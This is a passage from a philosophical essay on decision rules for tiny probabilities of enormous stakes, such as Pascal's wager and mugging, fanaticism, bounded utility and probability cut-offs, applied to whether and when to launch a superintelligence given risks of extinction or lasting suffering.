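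The expected value of launching is undefined even though bliss is a thousand times as likely as torment in this example. A cure for every disease wouldn't help, because it would change only the finite part of the calculation. Refusing to launch also has an undefined expected value if it leaves any chance of endless bliss and any chance of endless torment, perhaps because someone else launches later. In that case, we can't use expected value to say that either option is better or even that they are equally good.

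### Why a small chance is enough

Infinite stakes remain a problem unless it is certain that nothing lasts for ever. The usual physical arguments suggest that a civilisation would eventually run out of energy, but if someone is 99.9999 per cent sure of them, the remaining one-in-a-million chance multiplied by infinity is still infinity.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, thinks there is a non-negligible chance that physics permits an endless future. Known physics appears to rule this out, but many simple sets of physical laws would let a computation run forever, and another discovery on the scale of quantum mechanics might show that ours do too.

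Hájek and Jackson note that a possible event can have zero probability. A radium atom could decay at exactly noon, but the probability is zero because it could decay at infinitely many other instants. This doesn't justify setting the probability that physicists are wrong about energy to zero, because that possibility is much broader than decay at a single instant, and physicists have been wrong about fundamental matters before.

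Once we allow infinite values, they can also come from sources other than AI. Sampson, in *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, argues that people who worry about human extinction should worry more about trillions of people going to hell. He reasons that extinction is a finite loss because the universe will end in heat death, while hell is eternal. He estimates that about 6 per cent of professional philosophers believe in hell, and he doubts that anyone can justify a probability near zero. A commenter replied that such beliefs are poor evidence, and that preaching the wrong religion might send more people to hell. I find this a convincing reason not to fund missionaries, but it doesn't make the probability of hell zero, so hell would still make the expected value of an AI policy undefined.

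Banning infinite values from the calculation may not be enough. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, shows that expected values can be undefined even if every outcome is finite. His simplest example is the "Pasadena game", in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if that takes one toss, −2 if it takes two, 8/3 if it takes three, and so on, with gains and losses alternating and growing. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives

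1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

If we alternate gains and losses (1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on), the total approaches 0.69. If we take two gains for every loss (1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 and so on), the total of the same numbers approaches 1.04. We can reach any total by changing the order, and no order is the correct one.

If there is any chance that someone will play such a game with welfare as the prize, the expected value of the whole future is undefined. Wilkinson admits that this argument is not decisive, since we may know that nobody will ever play it. But the game shows that expected value can be undefined when the probabilities of enormous gains and losses shrink too slowly, which is roughly what people fear about the most extreme outcomes of AI.

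### What the repairs can do

One proposed fix is to compare options directly instead of calculating an expected value for each. For every way the world might be, we ask how much better one option would turn out than the other, and then we average the differences. Suppose you can play the Pasadena game either as it is or with a bonus of 1 whatever happens. Neither version has an expected value, but the one with the bonus is always better by exactly 1, so it is the better choice.

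This "relative expectation" works well for choices that don't affect the extreme outcomes. If curing malaria has no effect on whether anyone suffers for ever, we can treat the endless outcomes as the same with or without the cure, and go ahead with it. But launching a superintelligence might cause endless torment in some circumstances and prevent it in others. The differences then include both −∞ and +∞, so their average is undefined again. Wilkinson argues that several similar repairs also fail for the finite but badly behaved prospects we may face, although he describes a stronger one that might succeed.

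Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, replaces values with ratios. He compares two options, A and B, by how far each is above a baseline, Z:

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) ÷ (U(B) − U(Z)).

Dividing one infinite value by another is undefined, so Bartha takes the ratios themselves as the starting point. Measured against an ordinary life, a coin toss between that life and certain salvation is only half as good as wagering outright. This answers Duff and Hájek, and it fits the common-sense view that a 90 per cent chance of an infinite prize is better than a 10 per cent chance.

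For a bet with infinite stakes on both sides, we would also need to know how far endless torment is below the baseline compared with how far endless bliss is above it. This comparison is again the exchange rate between happiness and suffering, which we can't get from Bartha's formula.

A ranking would also still depend almost entirely on the extremes. Another repair, which Hájek has discussed, uses number systems in which an infinite number, ω (omega), behaves more like an ordinary one, so half of ω is less than ω. If bliss is worth ω and torment −ω, their probabilities *p* and *q* give a defined expected value of (*p* − *q*) × ω plus a finite number. But if *q* is larger than *p* by one part in a trillion, the result is worse than any finite loss, and ending all disease could not make up for it. Cures would matter only if *p* and *q* were exactly equal.

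### Pascal's mugging

A similar problem arises with finite numbers if they are large enough. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger's number, with a fourth arrow, is far larger still.

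The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the small chance that the threat is real still matters. A common way to assign probabilities makes a hypothesis less likely the longer its shortest description is. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to describe, so a threat to kill that many people is only slightly more complicated than a threat to kill ten. The stakes grow far faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected number of deaths is astronomical.

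*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) uses smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger is a magician who would keep any promise he made. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 days, which is more than the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over. Pascal's doubts about infinity give him no reason to refuse, because the mugger says his own powers are "strictly finite".

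Pascal's mistake may have been to name a probability before he heard the promise. Earlier in the conversation, he sensibly thought the mugger less likely to pay 20,000 livres than 100. If he had kept reasoning this way, so that the chance of receiving *x* happy days was always below one in *x* million, no promise could have been worth more than a millionth of a day. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) considers this defence but finds it too easy to get round. In the paper, the mugger brings in friends who silently make the same promise, and the number of friends doubles for every extra day. Pascal can lower his probabilities again, but then he is choosing them just to keep his wallet.

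They prefer a "many muggers" answer, modelled on the many-gods objection. Someone else in the alley might reward Pascal with just as many happy days for refusing. He has no reason to think this less likely, so the two possibilities cancel out and he can keep his wallet. They also argue that a being with almost unlimited powers would hardly need to rob people, so the attempted mugging is evidence against the mugger's story.

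Hiller and Hasan don't recommend ignoring small probabilities in general, because tiny chances cancel out only when the possibilities are symmetrical. Stepping away from a mugger, for example, makes it less likely that he will knock you out and creates no matching danger.

Yudkowsky had already considered and rejected the idea that the opposing stakes cancel out. Infinite stakes are easy to declare equal, but with finite stakes the probabilities would have to match exactly. Otherwise, a machine that maximised expected value would base its whole decision on whatever tiny difference was left.

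### A sure benefit and two enormous tails

Suppose an AI project is certain to produce 10¹⁰ QALYs, or ten billion years of healthy life. That is within the range of 4.9 billion to 31.5 billion healthy years that faster medical progress might provide. The project also has a tiny chance of leading to a future worth 10³⁰ QALYs and a slightly larger chance of leading to one worth −10³⁰ QALYs. A total of 10³⁰ QALYs equals 100 years of full health for each of 10²⁸ people.

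| Outcome | Probability | Value (QALYs) | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures | Certain | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Extremely good future | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Extremely bad future | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | −10³⁰ | −1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

The two tails add up to −10¹⁷ QALYs, ten million times the size of the sure benefit, so the project looks like a terrible idea. If we swap the two probabilities, the tails add up to +10¹⁷ and the project looks wonderful. The cures make almost no difference in either case. Even another 75 healthy years for everyone alive, about 620 billion years in total, would be about 160,000 times too small to change the answer.

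The verdict depends on a difference of 10⁻¹³ between two probabilities that nobody can measure. The cures would decide the matter only if the two probabilities were within 10⁻²⁰ of each other.

Hiller and Hasan's answer would apply if we had no reason to think either extreme more likely. The extremes would then cancel, and the project would be worth its ten billion healthy years. But the case for symmetry is weaker for AI than for magicians in an alley. The good extreme gains probability because most people want it, and the bad one because it could arise as a by-product or from a near miss. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these effects balanced to within 10⁻²⁰.

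Larger probabilities don't remove the problem. If the chances were 1.0 and 1.1 per cent, the tails would add up to −10²⁷ QALYs and outweigh the cures by even more. But people can at least look for evidence about probabilities of that size.

### The wager against AI, and for it

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), Leben applies Pascal's reasoning to whether we should build AI at all. He starts with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before scientists switched it on in 2008, a German chemist went to court, fearing it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Leben thinks we can ignore risks that implausible, but that the risk of AI destroying humanity is plausible enough to count. Since he treats the destruction of humanity as an infinite loss, that risk outweighs every finite benefit of AI.

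Hájek and Jackson cite the article for this argument against AI, but Leben goes on to conclude that we should build it. Humanity might also die out because it never built AI, for example if it faced a threat that only a superintelligence could deal with, and that would be an infinite loss too. Leben says the two infinite losses cancel out and leave only the finite benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease.

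I don't think this works. In the wager's arithmetic, building AI and not building it both have an expected value of −∞. Adding the end of all disease to −∞ still gives −∞, so the benefits can't break the tie. To be left with only the benefits, Leben would have to subtract one infinity from the other, which is undefined.

Leben's method also ignores how likely the two catastrophes are once both seem plausible. Suppose AI had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and going without it had a 0.1 per cent chance. The infinities would still cancel, and he would still recommend building it. Comparing the probabilities would be more sensible, but then the choice would depend only on which catastrophe was likelier, and the cures would not affect it.

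It is also doubtful that extinction is an infinite loss. Bostrom's most cautious figure for future lives is 10¹⁶, which is enormous but finite. If the loss is finite, its probability matters and we can compare the loss with other things. Endless torment is a better candidate for an infinite loss, but Leben doesn't discuss it.

Opponents of AI safety work often call it Pascalian, meaning that it relies on a tiny chance of a huge disaster. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a secular solstice celebration, Speyer says no major advocate has argued that way. But some people in the field now think humanity's chance of survival is tiny. If they are right, he argues, telling people to keep working because the future could be so bright is also Pascalian, since a mugger who promises utopia for five dollars is no more persuasive than one who threatens catastrophe.

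He does not reject every argument from a small probability. He puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at about one in a hundred million, and still thinks people should wear seatbelts. If a belt would save 40 years of life in such a crash, wearing it adds about 13 seconds of life expectancy, and fastening it takes two or three. Insurers and governments can check the crash figure against their records, but they have no such records for utopias.

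### Whether AI risk is a wager at all

Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues against dismissing the danger of extinction from AI as Pascalian. When Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, they gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion (10²¹) but that the stakes made up for it. Brennan's own guess is about 1 per cent, roughly the share of people with red hair, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

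The physicist Isidor Rabi made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*. When Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and explained that he meant ten per cent, Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

Brennan thinks people can learn to reason fairly well about chances of one in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion. Speculative estimates also contain larger errors, so the option that looks best is often the one whose benefits we have overestimated most. A probability of one in a sextillion is therefore a poor basis for a decision, even if the arithmetic is correct.

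For extinction, the reply seems right. The EA Forum's *Pascal’s mugging* page also warns against applying the term to every high-stakes argument regardless of probability. A reader of Brennan's article who works in AI safety raised the more serious objection that, even if the risk itself is not vanishingly small, the amount by which a typical person can change it is. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) builds a mugging on this idea. The mugger asks Pascal for a pint in a pub, relying on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it.

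The EA Forum page compares work on existential risk to voting. One person's vote also has a tiny effect, but few people think voting is a mistake. The comparison is a good one for people who are confident that their work helps, but less useful to those who can't tell whether it makes things better or worse. The Pascal's wager objection matters less for a government or a leading AI company, whose decisions could change the risk by whole percentage points.

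Brennan writes only about extinction, and the reply applies less well to lasting extreme suffering. Rough estimates for s-risks range from one in 15,000 to about 1 per cent. The highest is as ordinary a probability as Brennan's 1 per cent, and the lowest is close to the limit of what Brennan thinks people can handle. But these estimates are little more than guesses, while those for extinction come from surveys of hundreds of researchers. Someone could defend a much lower probability for a future in which most lives are worse than death.

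Yudkowsky gives another argument that the wager fails: the probability is tiny, and equally large payoffs on the other side are just as likely. He was writing partly about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and mentions the danger of waking up "in dystopia and not allowed to die". He calls such possibilities exotic and says they are too improbable to balance the good ones. That may be true, but it settles the matter only if the dystopia is about as bad as the good outcome is good. If it is a thousand times as bad, it needs only a thousandth of the probability to balance the good outcome.

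The choice of when to launch a superintelligence can also be Pascalian, turning on a tiny difference in probability, even if the risk itself is not tiny. Suppose the chance of lasting torment was agreed to be about 1 per cent whether developers launched now or in five years. With 10³⁰ QALYs at stake, a difference of one in a trillion between the two dates would be worth 10¹⁸ QALYs, far more than any cure, yet nobody could tell which date was safer by that margin. Extinction raises the same difficulty if all future lives count, but far less so if only people now alive count, because the loss is then limited to their remaining years.

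Brennan's reply doesn't work for suffering that never ends. It relies on the difference between a 1 per cent chance and a one-in-a-sextillion chance, but in Pascal's arithmetic, multiplying either one by an infinite loss gives the same infinite expected loss.

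## Decision rules for tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Under expected value, a difference of 10⁻¹³ between two probabilities can outweigh ten billion years of healthy life. Many people would take that as a reason to use another rule when probabilities are tiny, but every other rule also has implications that are hard to accept.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the problem with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of giving you ten years, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², or about 99.8 per cent, then 1,000 years with a probability of 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting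 it by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for a number of years with 50,000 zeros, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

There are three ways to respond:

- Reckless theories approve of all the trades. For any sure payoff and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the sure payoff.
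- Timid theories reject at least one trade. At some point a slight fall in probability matters so much that no finite increase in the prize could make up for it.
- Non-transitive theories treat each ticket as better than the one before, but deny that the last is better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about the third response. Its best-known drawback is that a person who thinks this way might also prefer the first ticket to the last. The devil could then charge a small fee to swap the last ticket for the first and start again.

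The same problem arises for suffering. Suppose you begin with less than one chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long torment. The devil offers to make the torment ten times shorter if you let him multiply its probability by about 1.001. Each trade seems sensible, but after 50,000 of them you face a year of torment for certain.

"Fanaticism" is the more common name for recklessness. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) divides it into a positive and a negative form. A positive fanatic would give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough good. A negative fanatic would accept any certain, finite loss to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough loss. Russell thinks the two naturally go together, although someone could accept only one. In the two-tailed example, an AI project offers sure cures worth 10¹⁰ QALYs, a 1.0 × 10⁻¹² chance of a future worth 10³⁰, and a 1.1 × 10⁻¹² chance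 of a future worth −10³⁰. A purely positive fanatic would build it, a purely negative one would refuse, and someone who is both would have to compare the two probabilities, which nobody can measure.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, asks whether you should spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. Your donation to the research would have a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of making it possible to create infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic would fund the research. Wilkinson's intuition is against it, but he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with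 a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

These studies give us reason to distrust the feeling that a small chance is the same as no chance. They are weaker evidence for fanaticism, because ignoring a 1 per cent chance can be a mistake even if ignoring a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ is not.

Fanaticism also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that someone who is fanatical about finite prizes will almost unavoidably be "infinity-obsessed" too. If a tiny chance of some finite number of happy years is better than a cure for every disease, the same chance of endless happiness must be better still. Parallel reasoning makes a negative fanatic obsessed with endless torment. Someone with both obsessions must again subtract infinity from infinity, which has no defined answer.

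Another problem comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with a probability of ½, 4 with a probability of ¼, 8 with a probability of ⅛ and so on. Its expected value is infinite, which is more than any prize it could pay. If you maximized expected value, you would want to hand back whatever you won and play again. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every fanatical theory, except those that reject the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

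Russell uses the same gamble against one of the main arguments for fanaticism, which depends on the premise that lives we can't affect make no difference to which option is better. In this version, the gamble, W, creates happy lives. Two other lotteries, X and Y, have the same odds as W, but each possible outcome has one life fewer, so each lottery is worse than W. If distant lives make no difference, two copies of W with the same result, one here and one in another galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there. But Russell links X and Y with an extra coin toss. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W, and on tails, they swap. Each lottery keeps its odds, but together they always create as many lives as the two copies of W, so they can't be worse.

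Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. Barrett (2024) argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that the more general problems for moderate views also affect fanatics, so there is little reason to give up common sense. This is a good reason to consider the moderate rules, but it doesn't help us choose among them.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes the simplest moderate rule, which is that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. A cut-off of one in a million removes both tails from the two-tailed example, so the project is worth its ten billion healthy years.

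This rule treats good and bad extremes alike only when their probabilities fall on the same side of the cut-off. If the cut-off were 1.05 × 10⁻¹², between the two probabilities, only the bad extreme would count. The project would then score about −1.1 × 10¹⁸ QALYs, 11 times worse than with no cut-off.

A cut-off much higher than one in a million is hard to justify. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely insure against risks of about that size. The low estimate for s-risks, one in 15,000, is nearly 70 times as high. To dismiss the risk of extreme suffering with this rule, someone would have to defend a far lower estimate.

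The rule's results also depend on how we divide up the possibilities, an objection Barrington (2022) raises in *Deontological decision theory*. Suppose there is a one-in-15,000 chance that a torment will begin in the next century, and it is equally likely to begin in any year. The chance for each year is one in 1.5 million, which is below the cut-off, so if we ignored every year's risk, we would ignore the whole risk. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson argue in *Against the de minimis principle* that such rules can also recommend ignoring a death that is certain to happen. For example, a policy that kills one person picked at random from everyone alive exposes each person to a risk of only one in 8.3 billion. They think a rule that avoided such mistakes would be too demanding for ordinary people to use.

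The rule has similar trouble with repeated risks. If the chance of a serious crash is one in a hundred million per car journey, drivers following the rule would leave their seatbelts off each time. Across 50,000 journeys, the total risk is about one in 2,000. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that someone who isn't a fanatic can still wear a seatbelt to reduce the overall risk. The same approach seems right for AI developers, whose decisions might each add very little to a large total risk.

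A better version, "tail discounting", ranks a choice's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. Dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change what is ignored, because that depends on the total chance of an outcome at least that extreme. If each slice is 0.01 per cent, both tails in the example are well inside the slices, so the choice depends on the cures.

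But a risk of one in 15,000, or about 0.007 per cent, would also be inside the slice, while a 1 per cent risk would be almost entirely outside it. So under the lower of the two rough estimates for s-risks, a developer could ignore lasting torment on any scale, but under the higher one, the torment could outweigh every cure.

Near the threshold, the results become bizarre. Beckstead and Thomas point out that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Likewise, a chance just below the threshold that 10⁸⁰ people are tormented would be no worse than a chance just above it that one person is. They consider this second result untenable.

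Petra Kosonen argues in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that people who ignore small probabilities should still be longtermists, giving priority to improving the very long-run future. According to an EA Forum post, *summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, she thinks this holds for tail discounting too. So a cut-off that protects people against muggers does not justify ignoring the distant future.

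Cut-offs also fail when the probabilities are ordinary and only the difference between them is tiny. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, thinks nearly every practical case is like this. A vote, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. Similarly, the choice between two launch dates might change a 1 per cent risk of lasting torment by one in a trillion. Discarding a 0.01 per cent slice of probability leaves nearly all of that risk in the calculation, so the tiny difference still outweighs any cure.

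### Putting a limit on value

A bounded utility function limits how much any outcome can count, however good or bad it is. One simple function is

u(v) = v ÷ (|v| + 10¹²),

where v is an outcome's value in QALYs and |v| is its size without the plus or minus sign. Small gains and losses count almost in proportion to their size. Enormous gains approach a utility of 1 and enormous losses approach −1, but neither ever reaches its limit. We then multiply each utility by its probability and add up the results, as with expected value.

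The cures have a utility of 10¹⁰ ÷ (1.01 × 10¹²), or about 0.01. Futures worth 10³⁰ and −10³⁰ QALYs have utilities of almost exactly 1 and −1. The tails therefore add (1.0 − 1.1) × 10⁻¹² = −10⁻¹³ to the expected utility, which is about a hundred billion times smaller in magnitude than the benefit of the cures. That benefit determines the result, and would still do so if the two probabilities were swapped.

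| Chance of good extreme | Chance of bad extreme | Total from the tails | Cures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | −10⁻¹³ | 0.0099 | Build |
| 1% | 1.1% | −0.001 | 0.0097 | Build |
| 1% | 3% | −0.02 | 0.0095 | Don't build |
| 3% | 1% | +0.02 | 0.0095 | Build |

(The cures count for slightly less in the lower rows because they add almost nothing to a future that is already extreme.)

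Since no utility can be larger than 1, an extreme outcome can never count for more than its probability. Bounded utility therefore makes very unlikely extremes negligible but still gives weight to probable ones, with no sharp cutoff between them. A one-in-15,000 chance of extreme suffering counts for at most 0.00007, about 150 times less than the cures. A 1 per cent chance counts for about as much as the cures. The decision therefore depends on whether the risk of extreme suffering from AI is nearer to one in 15,000 or to 1 per cent, which people can debate using evidence.

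Choosing 10¹² is a moral judgement, though. An outcome with that much value, about 120 healthy years for each person now alive, gets halfway to the limit. If we used 10²⁴ instead, the cures would score only 10⁻¹⁴, and the tails would outweigh them again, even at a probability of one in a trillion.

The same function applies to gains and losses, but it is harder to defend for losses. A certain loss of 10¹² QALYs scores −0.5 and a 49 per cent chance of losing 10³⁰ scores −0.49, so the gamble ranks higher even though the possible loss is a billion billion times larger. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower limit, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

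If we keep the upper limit but count losses in full proportion, as v ÷ 10¹², the double-sided wager becomes a one-sided wager against AI. In the original example, the good tail still contributes almost nothing, but the bad tail now contributes −1.1 million. The cures would determine the result only if the chance of the bad extreme were below about 10⁻²⁰.

Wilkinson objects that bounded utility makes choices depend on scale. For example, a 90 per cent chance of 2 × 10¹⁰ QALYs scores 0.018, which is better than the 0.0099 for a certain 10¹⁰. Multiplying every amount by 1,000 reverses the order, with the gamble at 0.86 and the sure thing at 0.91. This would be reasonable for money, since an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. It is odder when the units measure value itself, because the thousandth life saved seems worth as much as the first.

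A related objection is that distant events can change the answer. Suppose 10¹⁶ happy aliens once lived for 100 years each in a galaxy we can never reach. If the function applies to the total value of the universe, those 10¹⁸ QALYs have already brought its value very near the upper limit. The cures then add only about 10⁻¹⁴, while the one-in-a-trillion disaster would subtract about 2 × 10⁻¹², so we shouldn't build the AI, although we should if the aliens had never existed. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has some strange dependence of this kind, and Wilkinson raises the same objection to dependence on events in ancient Egypt.

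A defender can apply the function only to the difference that a choice makes, as in the table. But then the total score depends on how we group choices. A hundred projects, each worth 10¹⁰ QALYs, score about 0.99 in total if we judge them separately, but 0.5 if we judge them together.

### Cancelling opposite possibilities

Hiller and Hasan's "many muggers" reply keeps expected value and changes only which possibilities we count. It lets us ignore a remote possibility if the opposite choice could lead, with equal probability, to an outcome of equal value. Pascal can ignore the mugger's promise because he is just as likely to get an equal reward for keeping his wallet. Hiller and Hasan say the mugger's trick is to draw attention to one possibility while the matching one goes unnoticed.

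For AI, this means comparing the risk of torment if we build the system with the risk of equally bad torment if we don't. Good extremes are treated the same way. The rule doesn't help in the two-tailed example, where the probabilities differ and the unmatched probability of 10⁻¹³ still outweighs the cures.

Hiller and Hasan's example of a risk we shouldn't cancel is a frivolous drive. Its greenhouse gases have a slight chance of making the world better and a slightly larger chance of making it worse, so the risk counts against the trip. Building a superintelligence seems more like the drive than the mugging, because there are specific reasons to expect it to change the risk of extreme suffering, though people disagree about whether it would raise or lower that risk. In a footnote, Hiller and Hasan suggest that at least some small risks to future people do cancel, but they leave the argument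 for another occasion.

### Ignoring the outlandish

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, thinks cut-offs fail because they depend only on probability. He compares two offers that each cost only pocket change. In the first, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by casting a spell. In the second, a warlord is holding back medicine that could save millions of children, and offers to hand it over if Los Angeles has snow at daybreak a week from now. If both offers had the same expected value, Kaczmarek would refuse the man's offer but accept the warlord's, because snow in Los Angeles is only unlikely, while a working spell would overturn our understanding of how the world works.

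His first version of the rule lets people ignore any possibility that would require a large enough change to that understanding. This goes wrong when experts disagree about basic physics. A machine in your garage might be harmless under one theory of quantum gravity but destroy the world under another. If you think the theories are equally likely, you can't justify switching it on just because the disaster seems outlandish under one of them. Kaczmarek therefore counts a possibility as outlandish only if it occurs solely in models of the world that we scarcely believe and whose combined probability we consider tiny.

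Most routes to extreme suffering from AI don't meet this test. The median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey put a 90 per cent chance on digital minds being possible, so informed people give more than slight credence to models of the world that include them. A tyrant wouldn't need new laws of nature to keep prisoners alive for centuries with advanced medicine. Endless suffering is a better candidate because it conflicts with the usual account of energy and the expansion of the universe. Someone almost sure of that account could ignore both endless torment and endless bliss, leaving only finite stakes to compare. But Yudkowsky couldn't use the rule this way, because he thinks there is a non-negligible chance that physics permits an endless future.

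The answer in the two-tailed example depends on why the tails are so unlikely. If they require magic, we may ignore them. If they require only a long run of ordinary bad luck, such as 40 heads in a row (about one in 1.1 trillion), we have to count them, and the project looks terrible again.

Kaczmarek's rule, as worded, permits people to ignore outlandish possibilities but doesn't require them to. An enthusiastic developer could therefore count an outlandish paradise and ignore an equally outlandish torment. A fair version would require anyone who ignores one extreme to ignore the other when it is equally outlandish.

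In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith proposes a similar rule that lets us ignore events that are abnormal enough. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would need a lot of explanation. A lottery win is very improbable but fairly normal, because somebody has to win. Kaczmarek suspects that Smith's theory would allow people to ignore the chance of snow in Los Angeles, and so to turn down the warlord.

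Smith's rule avoids the problem of splitting a risk into small parts, because normality doesn't add up. "Either A or B happens" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. But sometimes risks ought to add up. If a thousand independent and equally abnormal disasters each had a 1 per cent chance, at least one would almost certainly occur, yet on this measure "at least one disaster" would be no more normal than any single one. The rule would therefore give no weight to the argument that s-risks could come about in many separate ways. Smith (2026) argues in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that reinterpreting the theory can partly answer critics who say that risks add up. His *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* replies to three objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson.

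It is hard to say how abnormal a catastrophe caused by superintelligence would be, because cruelty and neglect have many precedents but no machine has ever far exceeded the best humans at nearly everything. If the lack of precedent were enough reason to ignore the worst outcomes, it would also be enough reason to ignore the possibility that AI ends most disease, which would be unprecedented too.

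### Permitting either choice

Tarsney doubts that any rule can do everything opponents of fanaticism want. They want a guaranteed improvement always to be better than a small enough change in probability, however high the stakes. He proves that such a rule leads to circular preferences, given two modest assumptions: any outcome could be at least slightly better, and a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one.

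Suppose someone never lets a 1 per cent shift in probability outweigh a sure gain of one healthy year. A wheel with 100 equally likely numbers will be spun, and she starts with 101 healthy years whichever number comes up. The first trade adds a year whatever the result, but takes away 101 years if the wheel stops on 1. The second adds another year but takes away 101 if it stops on 2, and so on up to 100. She accepts every trade, because each offers a sure gain of a year in exchange for a 1 per cent shift in probability. After all 100 trades, she has gained 100 years and lost 101 whichever number comes up, so she is certain to have 100 years instead of the 101 she could have kept.

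A person who ignored only shifts in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ would need about 10¹⁵ trades to complete the circle, so nobody is likely to exploit her in practice. Tarsney still regards the circle as a serious drawback. The same proof works for harms. It also implies that under bounded utility and tail discounting, which avoid such circles, tiny shifts in probability must sometimes decide a choice.

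He recommends "permissivism", under which rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. In the version he favours, a person may have no preference between a sure benefit and a tiny shift in probability towards an enormous one. To avoid completing the circle of trades, she treats each choice as a commitment. After 99 trades at the wheel, she is committed to regarding her position as at least as good as the 101 years she started with, so she refuses the last trade, which would leave her with only 100 years.

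In the two-tailed example, she may build the AI for the sake of the cures or refuse because of the slightly larger bad tail. If the probabilities were swapped, she could still do either. Permissivism treats good and bad extremes alike, but it gives very little guidance when developers and their critics disagree about a launch that will affect everyone, because both sides could be rational even if they agreed on every probability.

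Permissivism is even less help if the worst outcomes have a probability of 1 or 3 per cent, because it is about arbitrarily small probabilities. It is compatible with a strict duty to avoid a 3 per cent risk of lasting torment, but it doesn't specify the probability at which that duty begins.

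## Choosing when the balance of good and bad extremes is unknown

The rules for tiny probabilities all require a single probability for each extreme outcome, even if it is a guess. Someone more candid about the guesswork might say only that the chance of a terrible future is between one in 15,000 and 1 per cent. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when uncertainty is so deep that people can't say whether an action would do more good than harm overall.

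*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with an example from Andreas Mogensen. A donor chooses between a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children and one that supplies bednets against malaria, which saves a life for a few thousand dollars. But each life saved also adds to the population, which over generations might speed up economic growth or might deplete resources and destabilise governments. If such distant effects make up most of the donation's impact, and the donor can't judge them, the donor doesn't know which charity is better.

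### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Greaves, Mogensen and others describe a clueless person's beliefs as the set of all probabilities that fit the evidence. One option is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high under every probability in the set and higher under some. A rule called "maximality" permits any option unless an available alternative is better than it in this sense.

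In Kollin and colleagues' version of the donation example, a wish is worth 1, a child's life 10, and the future 50 if resources last or −100 if they run out. If the donor pays for the wish, resources have a 30 per cent chance of running out, and the expected value is 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. If the donor buys bednets, that chance could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent, so the expected value ranges from 15 to −60. Since 6 falls inside that range, maximality permits either donation.

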